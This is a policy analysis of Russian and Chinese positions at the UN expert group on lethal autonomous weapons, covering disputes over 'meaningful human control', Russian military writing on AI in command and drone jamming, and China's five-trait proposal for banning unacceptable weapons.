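Russia's objection to "meaningful human control" began in 2018, when it questioned whether anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" human control should be. By 2024 it was arguing that the term has "no general relation to law" and only politicises the discussion. In 2025 it said the same of "context-appropriate human control and judgement", in effect the compromise wording of the chair's rolling text, and of the technical terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular result, and traceable if they can reconstruct how it was built and what it did.

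It is true that these terms do not come from the Geneva Conventions. But neither do "fault tolerance" and "upper-level control system". Russia's treatment of the technical terms is also inconsistent:

- "Increased reliability" heads its own list of control methods, in the same paper that rejects "reliability" as a concept.
- In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia wrote that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make LAWS more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. Four years later it counted predictability among the terms with no relation to law.
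- In June 2026 it cited "reliability, safety and robustness" as an advantage of military AI, and called reliability "subjective" and "non-legal" as a standard.

These statements can be consistent if Russia wants reliable weapons but does not accept that other governments have the right to decide whether its weapons are reliable enough. On this reading, Russia does not object to the qualities themselves but refuses to let anyone else assess them, and the claim that they are "non-legal" adds little to its argument.

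The June 2026 paper makes the point most openly about "responsible" use of military AI, a phrase that Western governments promote. Russia asks who determines whether a state's use is responsible, and by what criteria. It suspects that the leading countries would write standards that leave them free to act and hold back countries they consider "undesirable". It rejects the REAIM summits on responsible military AI for the same reason. The question is fair, because without an agreed judge, states can simply call their friends responsible. Russia proposes deciding everything by consensus, which would protect weaker states from imposed rules and also give Russia a veto over every criterion.

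Other delegations and campaigners have answered Russia's legal objection. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Pakistan told the expert group in March 2026 to ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether a word had appeared in IHL before. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, calls for states to negotiate the text into a legally binding instrument, which would turn non-legal terms into legal ones. But Russia is not alone in its objection. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from September 2026, the chair acknowledges that "some delegations" do not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed under IHL. The chair kept the paragraph, which many other delegations valued, and added an explanation of what the terms required.

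Russia is willing to use the term "human control" as long as no adjective qualifies it. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella.

### Machines and human error

Russia also argues that autonomy protects civilians. It wrote in 2024 that LAWS can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, "mental or physical state", and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes", and can guide weapons more accurately onto military targets. If this is right, a rule that keeps a person in the decision could lead to more civilian deaths, which would be a humanitarian argument against human control.

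Parts of the claim are plausible, since machines don't get tired or frightened or take revenge, as soldiers sometimes do. But Russia offers very little evidence. Its example in 2018 was the difference between unguided and guided bombs. That comparison supports better guidance to a target that a person has chosen, but it isn't evidence that a machine can choose the target. In 2019 Russia said it "presumes" that potential LAWS can outperform people, and by 2024 it called this "common knowledge", without citing any test or trial in between. For most of this period Russia also held that LAWS were a future development, so it is hard to see how anyone could have measured their error rate.

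Russia treats moral and religious attitudes as a source of error. Hatred of an enemy's religion can lead to atrocities, but conscience can also make a soldier refuse an unlawful order or hold fire when someone tries to surrender. A machine has neither prejudice nor conscience, and Russia takes only the lack of prejudice into account.

### What has changed since 2017

Russia's conclusion has not changed since the expert group first met in 2017, but its account of control has become much more detailed and its list of unacceptable terms has grown.

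| Paper | How states may keep control | Terms Russia rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | States choose the forms and methods | "Significant" human control, as impossible to measure |
| 2019 | An operator or upper-level system can intervene; states choose the rest | None named |
| 2021 | "Not only direct operation" can ensure control | "Meaningful human control"; "form and degree of human involvement" |
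| 2024 | Eight methods, and intervention by an operator or upper-level system | The same two |
| 2025 | The same, for all weapons with AI | Adds the compromise wording, four technical terms and "responsible" use |
| June 2026 | The eight methods, without the upper-level system | "Responsible" use; reliability, explainability and traceability |

Russia narrowed its definition between 2018 and 2019. In a 2018 paper, it quoted a working definition of an autonomous weapon system from its Ministry of Defence, which covered systems operated by remote control, autonomously or by some combination of the two. That would include most military drones, but Russia said in the same paper that it did not want drones discussed as LAWS. In 2019 it proposed the present definition, which requires full autonomy.

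In 2025, by contrast, Russia extended its eight methods, and the requirement that someone or something be able to intervene, to all weapons and military equipment with AI, including systems that it refuses to call LAWS. This does widen the commitment on paper. It constrains Russia little as long as each state chooses its own methods, but Russia can no longer say that human control is a question only for future weapons.

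### Military interest and great-power identity

The simplest explanation of Russia's position is that it wants these weapons and does not want rules that would slow it down. Defense One reported in 2017 that the Ministry of Defence had a military robotics programme running to 2025 and at least ten research centres working on autonomy in warfare. Optional controls and a definition that excludes current weapons suit a government doing this work.

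Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argued in 2022 that this explanation is incomplete. Russia trails the United States and China in AI. If its government knew this and cared only about relative power, it might be expected to support limits on the leaders, but it opposes them. Nadibaidze examined Russia's written papers and recordings of its statements in Geneva from 2014 to March 2022, and found two recurring ideas from Russian foreign policy: that the world has several centres of power, and that Russia must be treated as the equal of the others. These ideas explain Russia's warnings about "a particular group of States" dividing weapons into good and bad ones, and its insistence that each state set its own standard of control.

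Nadibaidze also found that Russia had not always rejected "meaningful human control". In 2017 Russia accepted that the concept might be useful, but in March 2019 its delegate warned that the concept could serve narrow national interests "in the right hands".

A country that is behind in autonomous weapons may still have an interest in opposing limits, because it expects the leaders to evade them or because cheap autonomous weapons would make up for weaknesses elsewhere in its forces. The United States also reaches nearly the same conclusion about existing law, though it has no need to demand recognition as a great power. Interest probably explains why Russia refuses new rules, but identity better explains the way it argues against them, especially why so much of its case concerns who would write and apply the standard. Nadibaidze presents the two explanations as complementary and does not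 claim to have shown that identity causes the policy. The complaint about rules for "undesirable" countries in the June 2026 paper, written four years after Nadibaidze's study, fits the study closely, though a government protecting its arms industry could have written the same sentence.

Sam Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military robotics, gave a more modest reason in 2017, telling Defense One that the Russians were themselves unsure how AI-driven robots would work in battle. That uncertainty would make any government slow to accept definitions, although the explanation is less convincing after years of war with drones.

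### Discretion without a minimum

The most damaging criticism of Russia's position is that it sets no standard a state could fail, since each state may choose its own form of control and no form is compulsory. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the expert group that without specifications states could fall back on "nominal human control". It cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, which grows as the machine becomes more autonomous. An operator who has passed a training course and presses a button when prompted would satisfy at least one of Russia's eight methods.

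Russia replies that existing law already sets a minimum. A state may choose how to control its weapon, but it must distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the weapon strikes indiscriminately, the attack is unlawful whatever control methods the state chose, and the official who ordered it is answerable. Control is a means to lawful results, and different weapons need different methods because a minefield-clearing robot and an armed patrol boat have little in common. Russia adds that its legislation "fully provides for" the 2019 Guiding Principles, and it cites the Ministry of Defence's 2022 concept on AI weapons as part of its domestic rules.

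The reply rebuts the claim that Russia wants autonomous weapons to operate without law, but it is less convincing about control. A rule about results applies after the strike and depends on what the commander could foresee. Limits on area or duration, set before launch, make the results foreseeable. Other governments also cannot tell whether a state's chosen methods are adequate, because Russia rejects both a common procedure for reviews and any duty to publish their results.

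Russia's own papers contain most of the basis for a minimum requirement. In 2021 Russia acknowledged that limits on targets, time and area help a weapon comply with IHL. In June 2026 it wrote that "a unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies in practice is a necessary precondition for states to meet their obligations. Russia could agree, consistently with both statements, that some such limits are compulsory for every autonomous weapon and let each state set the figures, but so far it has said only that states may use such limits.

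## What Russian officers write about autonomy and command

At the UN, Russia wants each state to decide for itself how to control autonomous weapons. Its officers' writing at home is a better guide to what Russia might choose for its own forces, above all their articles in *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the flagship journal of the General Staff. Much of this writing is about command, meaning how a headquarters learns what is happening, settles on a plan and sends out orders. The prevailing view is that AI should advise the commander, who should make the decisions. Russian writers agree less about robots that pick their own targets, and the war in Ukraine has made that question more pressing.

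### The unpublished Concept of 2022

Russia has an official Concept on the development and use of weapons with AI but has not published it. Citing a Russian diplomat's speech at the UN, Zysk (2023) reports in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that the government adopted the Concept in July 2022 and apparently classified it. Outsiders therefore do not know what it requires of commanders.

Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, describes a March 2023 document released by the Ministry of Defence. He writes that it was then the only official public Russian document on military AI and that it "enshrines human control over many aspects" of the technology's use. "Many aspects" suggests not all. Bendett does not name the document, which may be a public version of the Concept. Russia's 2021 national code of ethics for AI applies only to civilian systems.

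The ministry also has an AI department that coordinates research and procurement. Zysk dates it to 2021 and Bendett to September 2022, perhaps because the ministry announced it in one year and opened it in the next. If the earlier date is right, the department is older than the Concept. Its head, Vasilii Yelistratov, wanted a database of useful AI technologies. Projects that pass the department's assessment go for testing to ERA, a military research park that opened in 2018 and has had an AI laboratory since 2019. This technical work does not amount to supervising how commanders use the weapons.

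### Automated command as a Soviet inheritance

Russian officers wrote about automated command for decades before they wrote about AI. The usual term is *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya* (ASU), an automated system of command and control. "Control" here translates *upravlenie* (steering), not *kontrol'* (oversight), so articles about these systems are mainly about running forces.

According to Puranen and Kukkola, even the most developed of these systems follow fixed rules and do not learn. Such a system might assign each incoming aircraft to the nearest battery that still has missiles. The Soviet Union also built automation into weapons. Zysk's examples include the Granit anti-ship missile, whose on-board computer ran what Russian sources now call AI algorithms, and the Don-2N radar near Moscow, which automatically detects nuclear warheads and passes the data to interceptor launchers.

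Officers trained in this tradition are unlikely to be shocked that a machine carries out part of an attack. The tradition also helps explain why Russian diplomats treat "highly automated" weapons as nothing new.

Russia's military aims to build a single network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, traces this effort to the early 2000s. The Defence Ministry began with standards for terminology, system design, equipment, information and communications, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for command computers.

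Work on the standards continues. A. A. Protasov and colleagues wrote about it in a 2025 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, which CSIS uses in its account of the system. AI depends on these standards because software cannot combine reports from two brigades if each records a target's position in a different format. CSIS finds that the existing standards are partly obsolete and that the ministry still gathers requirements for new software largely through paper questionnaires.

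### AI as an aid to the commander's decision

V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general who then headed the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, argued for the commander's role in *Voennaya Mysl* in April 2021. Fink (2021) reviewed the article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, written for the NATO Defense College. Burenok complained that it had become fashionable to call almost any programmed device AI. He distinguished automated systems, which follow rules their designers wrote in advance, from AI, which can make decisions using mixed and incomplete information and reprogram itself when it meets a situation its algorithms do not cover.

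Burenok concluded from this distinction that automation can only prepare the information a commander uses to decide. Combat situations do not repeat, he argued, so nobody can write an algorithm for every case. He thought weapons were easier to automate because their task is much narrower. He expected AI to direct drone swarms soon, and named software that distributes targets among weapons as one of the world's priorities in military AI.

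Burenok ended by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path", with consequences that people do not yet fully understand. This warning does not cover all autonomous weapons, since a loitering munition with a fixed recognition program can find a tank and dive on it without changing its algorithms.

Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov, Major General A. V. Smolovyi and reserve Colonel I. A. Terentiev argued in *Voennaya Mysl* in June 2022 that combat is becoming so fast and destructive that a commander's mistakes have worse consequences, and that sometimes there will be no time to correct them. They therefore expect armies to join reconnaissance and strike weapons in single networks to shorten the delay between finding a target and hitting it. They write that AI-based systems will keep decisions accurate at this pace,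 which they call "the reality of tomorrow". CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) contains an English translation of the article.

The three officers do not explain who will make those decisions. If there is no time to correct mistakes, whether a commander or a machine makes them, the argument needs evidence that the machine makes fewer, and the article gives none. The officers also point out that a more complex command system gives an enemy more vulnerable parts to attack, but they do not apply this point to AI.

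Western scholars often cite the article, although only one short passage is about AI. It mentions robots mainly in a list of features common to future wars. It often uses the word "autonomous", but to describe groups of troops that fight on their own, not machines. The translation is rough and renders Smolovyi's surname as "Resin", the meaning of the Russian word *smola*.

Other Russian military publications are more specific about what the software would do. According to CSIS, an "intelligent component" of the command system would forecast the course of a battle, including the depth and speed of an advance and the expected losses, and use these forecasts to draw up alternative plans for both sides. The commander would then choose, which leaves the decision with a person, at least formally. But an officer with two minutes to choose among three plans may not be able to check the forecasts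 behind them, and will probably take the one the software ranks first.

### Why Russian writers want to keep the commander

Some writers in the Ministry of Defence doubt that AI could ever replace a commander. As Bendett summarises their argument, a neural network learns from a limited sample of what its experts know and what official documents and manuals contain, and its solutions will not go beyond that sample. A human commander under pressure may try something risky and original that appears in no manual. The commander draws on a lifetime of experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

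This is a reasonable argument about generalship, but the evidence doesn't show that no program could ever do it. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have found moves in chess and Go that no human expert taught them. War is much harder to simulate than a board game, so there is still some reason for doubt about command.

The argument is much weaker for weapons, because a drone doesn't need a lifetime of experience to recognise a tank. Burenok's point about narrow tasks supports the same conclusion. Both arguments are about military effectiveness, whereas the Red Cross wants human control so that someone can make the judgements the law requires. A commander who keeps the decision because software is not yet good enough may give it up when the software improves.

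Russian writers also discuss ethics. Puranen and Kukkola cite Galkin and Stepanov, who wrote in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2021 about the safety of AI in military systems, and Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin, who called in 2023 for an assessment of the technology's risks. But according to Bendett, even the ethical debate tends to come back to whether AI can imitate a commander's thinking.

### A human in the loop, for now

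In 2023 Bendett described keeping a human in the loop as the ministry's guiding approach to research and development. Officials said that AI should give people better information sooner and that the final decision always belongs to the commander. Bendett also found experts who thought the military intended to move entirely from human to machine decisions. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, roughly Russia's equivalent of DARPA, said that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

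A third position lies between these, in which people watch the battlefield, analyse the robots' decisions and monitor attack commands as they are issued. Western engineers would call this a human *on* the loop.

Russian writers forecast more autonomy for robots than for command. Puranen and Kukkola found that some expect the most advanced machines to be fully autonomous, choosing and acting on targets independently or in swarms. Russian scholars expected autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years to develop, and usually dismissed the idea of "terminator" androids. These estimates date from 2021 to 2023, which would put the robots' arrival in the 2030s.

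President Putin seems less patient than the officers. According to Zysk, he had drones in Ukraine in mind when he told the Defence Ministry's board that the most effective weapons are those that work quickly and almost automatically.

Western specialists draw different conclusions from this material. Zysk calls the government's approach to full autonomy ambiguous and thinks ethical limits are unlikely to slow Russian development much. Bendett takes the commitment to having a human decide more seriously but expects the debate about it to last for years. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian thinkers give AI a supporting role in command and, unlike their Chinese counterparts, do not usually endorse merging human and machine thinking. CSIS finds that authority and responsibility stay "firmly" with commanders.

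Much of this disagreement arises because CSIS is describing command systems, while Zysk's doubts concern weapons that attack without human intervention. Both can be right, since a general may insist on choosing the plan and still let a drone choose its target. The studies also share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Zysk, for instance, relies partly on Fink's review for the distinction between automation and AI.

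Zysk also differs from Puranen and Kukkola on how radical Russian thinking about AI is. Zysk writes that the leadership both hopes for and fears AI, which could transform warfare but also threaten Russia's survival. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that for the Russians AI is "just a tool", which they fit into older ideas about firepower, deterrence and information. Yet Puranen and Kukkola also cite Russian authors who expect AI to make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Such weapons would change war a great deal, so the "just a tool" conclusion probably understates what some of these authors believe.

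### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Before 2022, Russian theorists argued about how much technology would change war. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* describes one school that expected "non-contact" war, fought at long range with precision weapons, and another that insisted "war will remain war" and that hard power would still decide it. Serzhantov and his co-authors leaned towards the first school. Their article, published four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, reported a consensus among military experts that large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030.

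Puranen and Kukkola, whose Russian journal sources end in October 2024, write that the war has shifted attention back to large conventional fighting, at least for now. In 2025, one Russian author called the conflict a "watershed war" because it contradicted earlier theory.

It has also shifted effort from the large command network to smaller programs that each do one job. An earlier attempt to give front-line units a common digital system reached production in 2018, but its data links were unreliable and vulnerable to jamming. CSIS reports that by early 2025 Russian military scholars openly admitted that the armed forces still had no full system for managing drones and were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. This admission is more credible than most claims in this literature because people can be punished for discrediting the army.

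The issue is urgent because drones now do so much of the fighting. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, a deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. Software called Glaz/Groza links drones to the artillery. The drone's operator marks a target with a crosshair, the program calculates the coordinates and the aim, and an officer sends the fire mission to the guns. This has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, and a person still chooses the target.

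Articles from 2025 are closer to such practical problems than to the forecasts of 2022:

- Kuklin (2025), in *Analysis of Reconnaissance Information About Enemy Objects Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, writes from the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy, which teaches Glaz/Groza. Kuklin argues that staffs must analyse reconnaissance reports quickly enough to hit important targets that keep moving, because timely fire on them strongly affects the outcome of a battle. Kuklin proposes methods for automating the work and describes it as creative, although other Russian writers treat creativity as the human commander's advantage.
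- Zatsarinny and Ivanov (2025), in *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, write as researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences. They set out the reasons for bringing AI into the armed forces and the main problems to solve first, with particular attention to American policy and to the training of specialists. Their interest in the United States fits Puranen and Kukkola's finding that fear of falling behind the Americans shapes Russian thinking.

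Russian officers still hope for an AI adviser and still promise that a person will decide, but the technology has not developed in the order that the theory would suggest. CSIS reports that, on the usual nine-point scale of technological readiness, the Russian military rates image and signal recognition at 6 to 9, meaning they work in prototypes or in the field. The military rates language processing, which an adviser needs to read orders and reports, at only 1 to 3, the research stage. Russian analysts found that paperwork takes up more than 55 percent of the time commanders spend planning and running operations.

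The most mature software therefore recognises and tracks targets, the part of AI most relevant to the dispute in Geneva. The low rating for language may already be out of date, or may soon be, because Russian developers are adapting foreign models such as Qwen and Llama for military use.

### Jamming and the pull towards autonomy

The strongest military reason to let a drone act alone is that the enemy can cut its link to the operator. In a July 2022 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, which CNA also translated, Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny wrote that small drones, especially commercial ones, are highly sensitive to interference with their control signal and satellite navigation. They added that the drones' ground stations give off radiation that an enemy can easily detect, and are vulnerable to attack once found. The officers were explaining how to defeat enemy drones,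 but Russia's own drones have the same weaknesses.

CSR North-West (2026), a Russian think tank, reported in a presentation on battlefield robots that light drones began to lose effectiveness in 2025 as both sides filled the front with short-range jammers. It said the time from detection to strike was seconds or minutes.

A drone that can finish its attack without a signal solves much of this problem. In the simplest version, the operator selects a vehicle on the screen and the software keeps tracking it after the video cuts out. CSIS lists such "autonomous terminal functions" among the uses of AI that Russia has prioritized. This drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, because a person chose the target. But once the signal is lost, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle. The operator has therefore lost the ability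 to make a "timely intervention and deactivation", one of the eight methods of control that Russia lists at the UN.

Jamming may also cut the link before the operator has found a target. The drone can then turn back, crash or search for a target by itself, and only the last option can still damage the enemy. Searching by itself also makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition. Going from tracking a chosen vehicle to searching for another is a fairly small technical step because both rely on image recognition, but searching requires the software to tell a military truck from a civilian one without help.

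An army can avoid this step when its drones are jammed by switching frequencies or guiding them through a fibre-optic cable, both of which keep the operator in charge. CSIS found in 2025 that Russian drones still depended mainly on human control, with limited autonomy. Burenok's argument for keeping a commander is of little help in choosing between these options, because it concerns the choice of a plan at headquarters, while a jammed drone has to respond within seconds.

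## China at the United Nations: ban a narrow class and keep the rest under human control

Unlike Russia, China has said that the existing law of war has a gap that a treaty should fill. Its stated position is therefore closer to the Red Cross's than to Russia's or the United States'. But the weapons China has offered to ban are so far outside human control that few armies would want them, and China would let each state decide how to control the rest. It also wants governments to agree on a definition before they negotiate a treaty.

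### From a legal gap to a ban on use

China criticised existing law most sharply in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016). It accepted that IHL should govern LAWS "in principle" but doubted that the law would work. China was unsure whether such weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and said outright that they could not make decisions about proportionality. It also expected that holding anyone accountable would be difficult. Russia relies on Article 36 reviews as a safeguard, but China argued that reviews could not solve these problems because they differ from state to state and their findings are not binding.

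China therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or make them. A similar LAWS protocol would still let states research and produce these weapons.

China's position became less clear in April 2018. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) found that a new Chinese paper had dropped the 2016 paper's support for a protocol. China now asked only for full consideration of how "general legal norms" apply, and warned against premises that might "impede the development of AI technology". Days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban would cover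 only their use. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban, although the campaign also wanted to stop development and production.

A ban on use alone would be easier to verify than a ban on development, because other governments may learn of a strike but can hardly inspect the code in another army's laboratory. It would also allow research to continue, and much of that research also serves civilian robots. But a state could still design, test and stockpile the weapons, and would then need only an order to use them. Its rivals would know this and have a reason to build their own.

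China's next paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), covers all military AI and does not mention a ban. Ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal on the subject, according to the state news agency Xinhua. China asked states to restrain their own research, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to avoid the "premature use" of dangerous technologies. It also wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but did not explain which systems are relevant. Chinese officials have repeated this wording with small variations ever since.

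China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) again called for a ban, and this time also for human control. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Seven European states proposed their own two-tier approach the same year. In November 2022 China submitted a broader paper on AI, warning that misuse of the technology could undermine human dignity and equality, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022).

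### The five traits of an unacceptable weapon

In 2022, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it identified by five traits. It had used nearly the same list in 2018 to describe LAWS in general, so a weapon without these traits did not count as a LAWS at all. Under the 2022 proposal, such a weapon could still be an autonomous weapon that needs regulation, so the proposal covers more weapons than the 2018 one.

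*Lethality* means that the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload, so a surveillance drone never qualifies, however autonomous it is. China argues that discussions that stray from lethality would go against the goal of the CCW. This is hard to reconcile with China's own model for a treaty, the ban on blinding lasers, because those weapons injure people without killing them. Denmark made a related objection in September 2026, telling the expert group that IHL rules on means and methods of warfare contain no criterion of lethality, according to a United Nations transcript.

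*Autonomy* means that no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task". The Red Cross considers only whether a person intervenes when the weapon selects and attacks a target. Under China's wording, a weapon might lack this trait if a human acts at any single stage, for instance if an operator confirms that a drone has reached its search area and leaves everything else to the software. China does not say whether the order to launch is part of the task, but presumably it is not, since otherwise no weapon would have this trait.

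*Impossibility for termination* means nobody can stop the operation once it has started. A weapon with a shutdown command would fall outside the class, and one with a self-destruct timer might too. It is unclear whether a shutdown command still counts while the enemy is jamming the radio link.

*Indiscriminate killing* means the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A drone that searches for tanks would not have this trait, even if it often mistook tractors for tanks, because it would still be selecting targets.

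*Evolution* means the weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people expected. A recognition program that engineers train before the mission and then freeze does not evolve in this sense. The Russian general V. M. Burenok warned of the same danger in systems that change their own algorithms. China doesn't specify whose expectations count, and it acknowledged in 2022 that autonomy and evolution both need "more specific evaluation criteria".

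### Whether a weapon must have all five

The 2022 paper is ambiguous about how many of these traits a weapon needs before states should ban it. China writes that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, but in the next paragraph it proposes a treaty to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The looser phrase already appeared in an unofficial translation that China (2022) provided in July, so it is not an error introduced in the official August version, which the UN issued only in English.

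Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) treats the five traits as cumulative, so a weapon with only four would escape the ban. A more generous reading is that the five are examples, and that states could declare a weapon unacceptable for other reasons.

China has said that having all five traits is enough for a weapon to be banned, but it has not said that a weapon with four is acceptable. Still, it has proposed a treaty only for weapons with all five, and Mako reports that China kept this threshold through the expert group's 2025 sessions. The cumulative reading, under which a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, is therefore the safer guide to what China would sign. The phrase "not limited to" could make the banned class smaller still, because a government could use it to demand a sixth trait.

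### The test for an acceptable weapon

China says an acceptable weapon can have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as it is always under human control. It explains control to mean that people can use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, that they can suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with the principles of international humanitarian law.

| | Unacceptable weapon | Acceptable weapon |
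|---|---|---|
| Human role | None during the entire task | Always under human control |
| Stopping it | Nobody can | People can suspend it at any time |
| Targets | Kills regardless of target | Complies with distinction, proportionality and precaution |
| Learning | Expands its functions beyond human expectations | No specific rule, but the weapon must be reliable and manageable |
| Consequence | International ban | Measures that each state chooses |

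If a weapon must have all five traits to count as unacceptable, some weapons fit neither category. For example, a weapon that attacks only radars and that nobody can stop after launch does not count as acceptable, but it does not have all five traits either. China does not say what states should do about such weapons.

None of the three conditions requires a person to choose the target or approve the strike, so a human on the loop is enough to meet them. China also does not say that this person must understand the situation or have time to react, both of which the Red Cross listed as conditions for real supervision.

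The power to suspend the weapon at any time is still a demanding requirement. Taken literally, it would exclude a loitering munition that has lost its radio link and keeps searching. It is also stricter than Russia's position. China makes intervention by "human beings" part of the definition, whereas Russia lists intervention as one of several possible methods of control and would let another machine do it.

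Other passages weaken the requirement. In 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can suspend a weapon. In 2022 China added that states should take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields", which an army could cite as a reason to let jammed drones keep operating. It also wanted countries to choose their own measures and how to implement them "based on their own national situation". China would thus accept an international rule only for weapons that hardly anyone wants, and let each government regulate the others.

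China does offer those governments some guidance. It calls for "tiered and categorized regulation", in which the rules vary with the situation and the degree of autonomy. It wants restraint in research, systematic training for the people who develop and use the weapons, and human–machine interaction throughout a weapon's life. It also asks the expert group to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons and anti-personnel from anti-equipment ones. China does not propose a different rule for each kind, whereas the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

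### "Human control" without "meaningful"

In 2016 China named "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" as examples of "vague concepts" that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. Its 2021 and 2022 papers and its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI refer to "human control" with no adjective. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports the same wording from June 2026, when Shen called for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control "at all times". China's own papers therefore don't support Mako's claim, written for the Lieber Institute, that China has consistently insisted on "Meaningful Human Control".

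Mako defines the term as sufficient human oversight and judgement, particularly over choosing and engaging targets, but China's test for an acceptable weapon includes no such requirement. He may be using the term as shorthand, since it is common in this debate, but a reader who relied on his description would expect China to accept the campaigners' list of safeguards.

Russia also leaves out the adjective "meaningful", but because it wants each state to settle the matter for itself. In 2016 China reasonably wanted a stricter definition than the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", provided. Its 2022 test is the closest it has come to a definition of its own, but words such as "credible" and "manageable" are no more precise than the terms it rejected.

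### How little the ban would cover

Critics object that hardly any weapon would meet China's description of an unacceptable one. Kania argued that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the 2018 list if a person had even a limited role, if the weapon could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, or if it had a failsafe that shut it down after a malfunction. Kania concluded that a ban on these terms could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimise the autonomous weapons it left out.

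Kania also compared the list with the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition would cover many of the weapons that governments discuss in Geneva. So the PLA had a broader concept available, though the dictionary was defining a type of technology, not proposing a ban.

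Together, the traits also describe a weapon that an army would have little reason to buy. A weapon that cannot be recalled, attacks without regard to target and develops functions nobody planned could easily kill the commander's own troops. Existing law already provides most of the case against such a weapon, because one that kills regardless of target cannot comply with the rule of distinction. If indiscriminate killing is a necessary trait, the treaty would mainly ban weapons that are already unlawful.

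Members of the Chinese delegation to the expert group answered this criticism in interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023). They did not regard the definition as narrow, and they expected rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, it makes sense to ban the worst weapons before anyone has them, as states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely.

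The delegates are right that a ban can be worthwhile before the weapon exists, and states give up a weapon more easily when no general depends on it. But their reply concerns only human oversight. A cumulative ban covers only weapons that meet every criterion, so it would still allow a weapon with no oversight if that weapon attacked selectively or had a timer. Qiao-Franco and Bode themselves judged that China's definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. China could answer the criticism more fully by agreeing to ban any lethal weapon that no human can stop, whether or not it learns.

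### Definitions first, and a treaty "when the conditions are mature"

China has insisted on definitions throughout. In 2016 it called them the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else, and in 2022 the key to negotiating any practical control measures. It argues that states cannot ban or regulate a weapon until they know what it is, and that the technology has so many civilian uses that a loose definition could restrict peaceful research. China also argues that a weapon can be autonomous at one step of an attack, such as observation, without causing indiscriminate harm, so a general ban could take away legitimate means of defence. It adds that clear categories would help developing countries in particular to follow the discussion.

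In a speech to the expert group in September 2026, China objected to a proposed addition to the chair's draft characterisation of LAWS. The draft excluded a weapon if the personnel using it determine the specific target, and delegations were considering whether those people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". According to the United Nations transcript, China replied that armies have had passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know the exact moment in advance. The addition would therefore bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

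China's general point was sound, because every extra condition on an exclusion means fewer weapons qualify for it. Its example is less convincing if China meant mines, since the person who lays a mine does not determine a specific target either. Israel also wanted the phrase deleted, and Japan doubted that anyone could determine the moment precisely. China offered a compromise in which states "may" take the moment into account, depending on the operational context.

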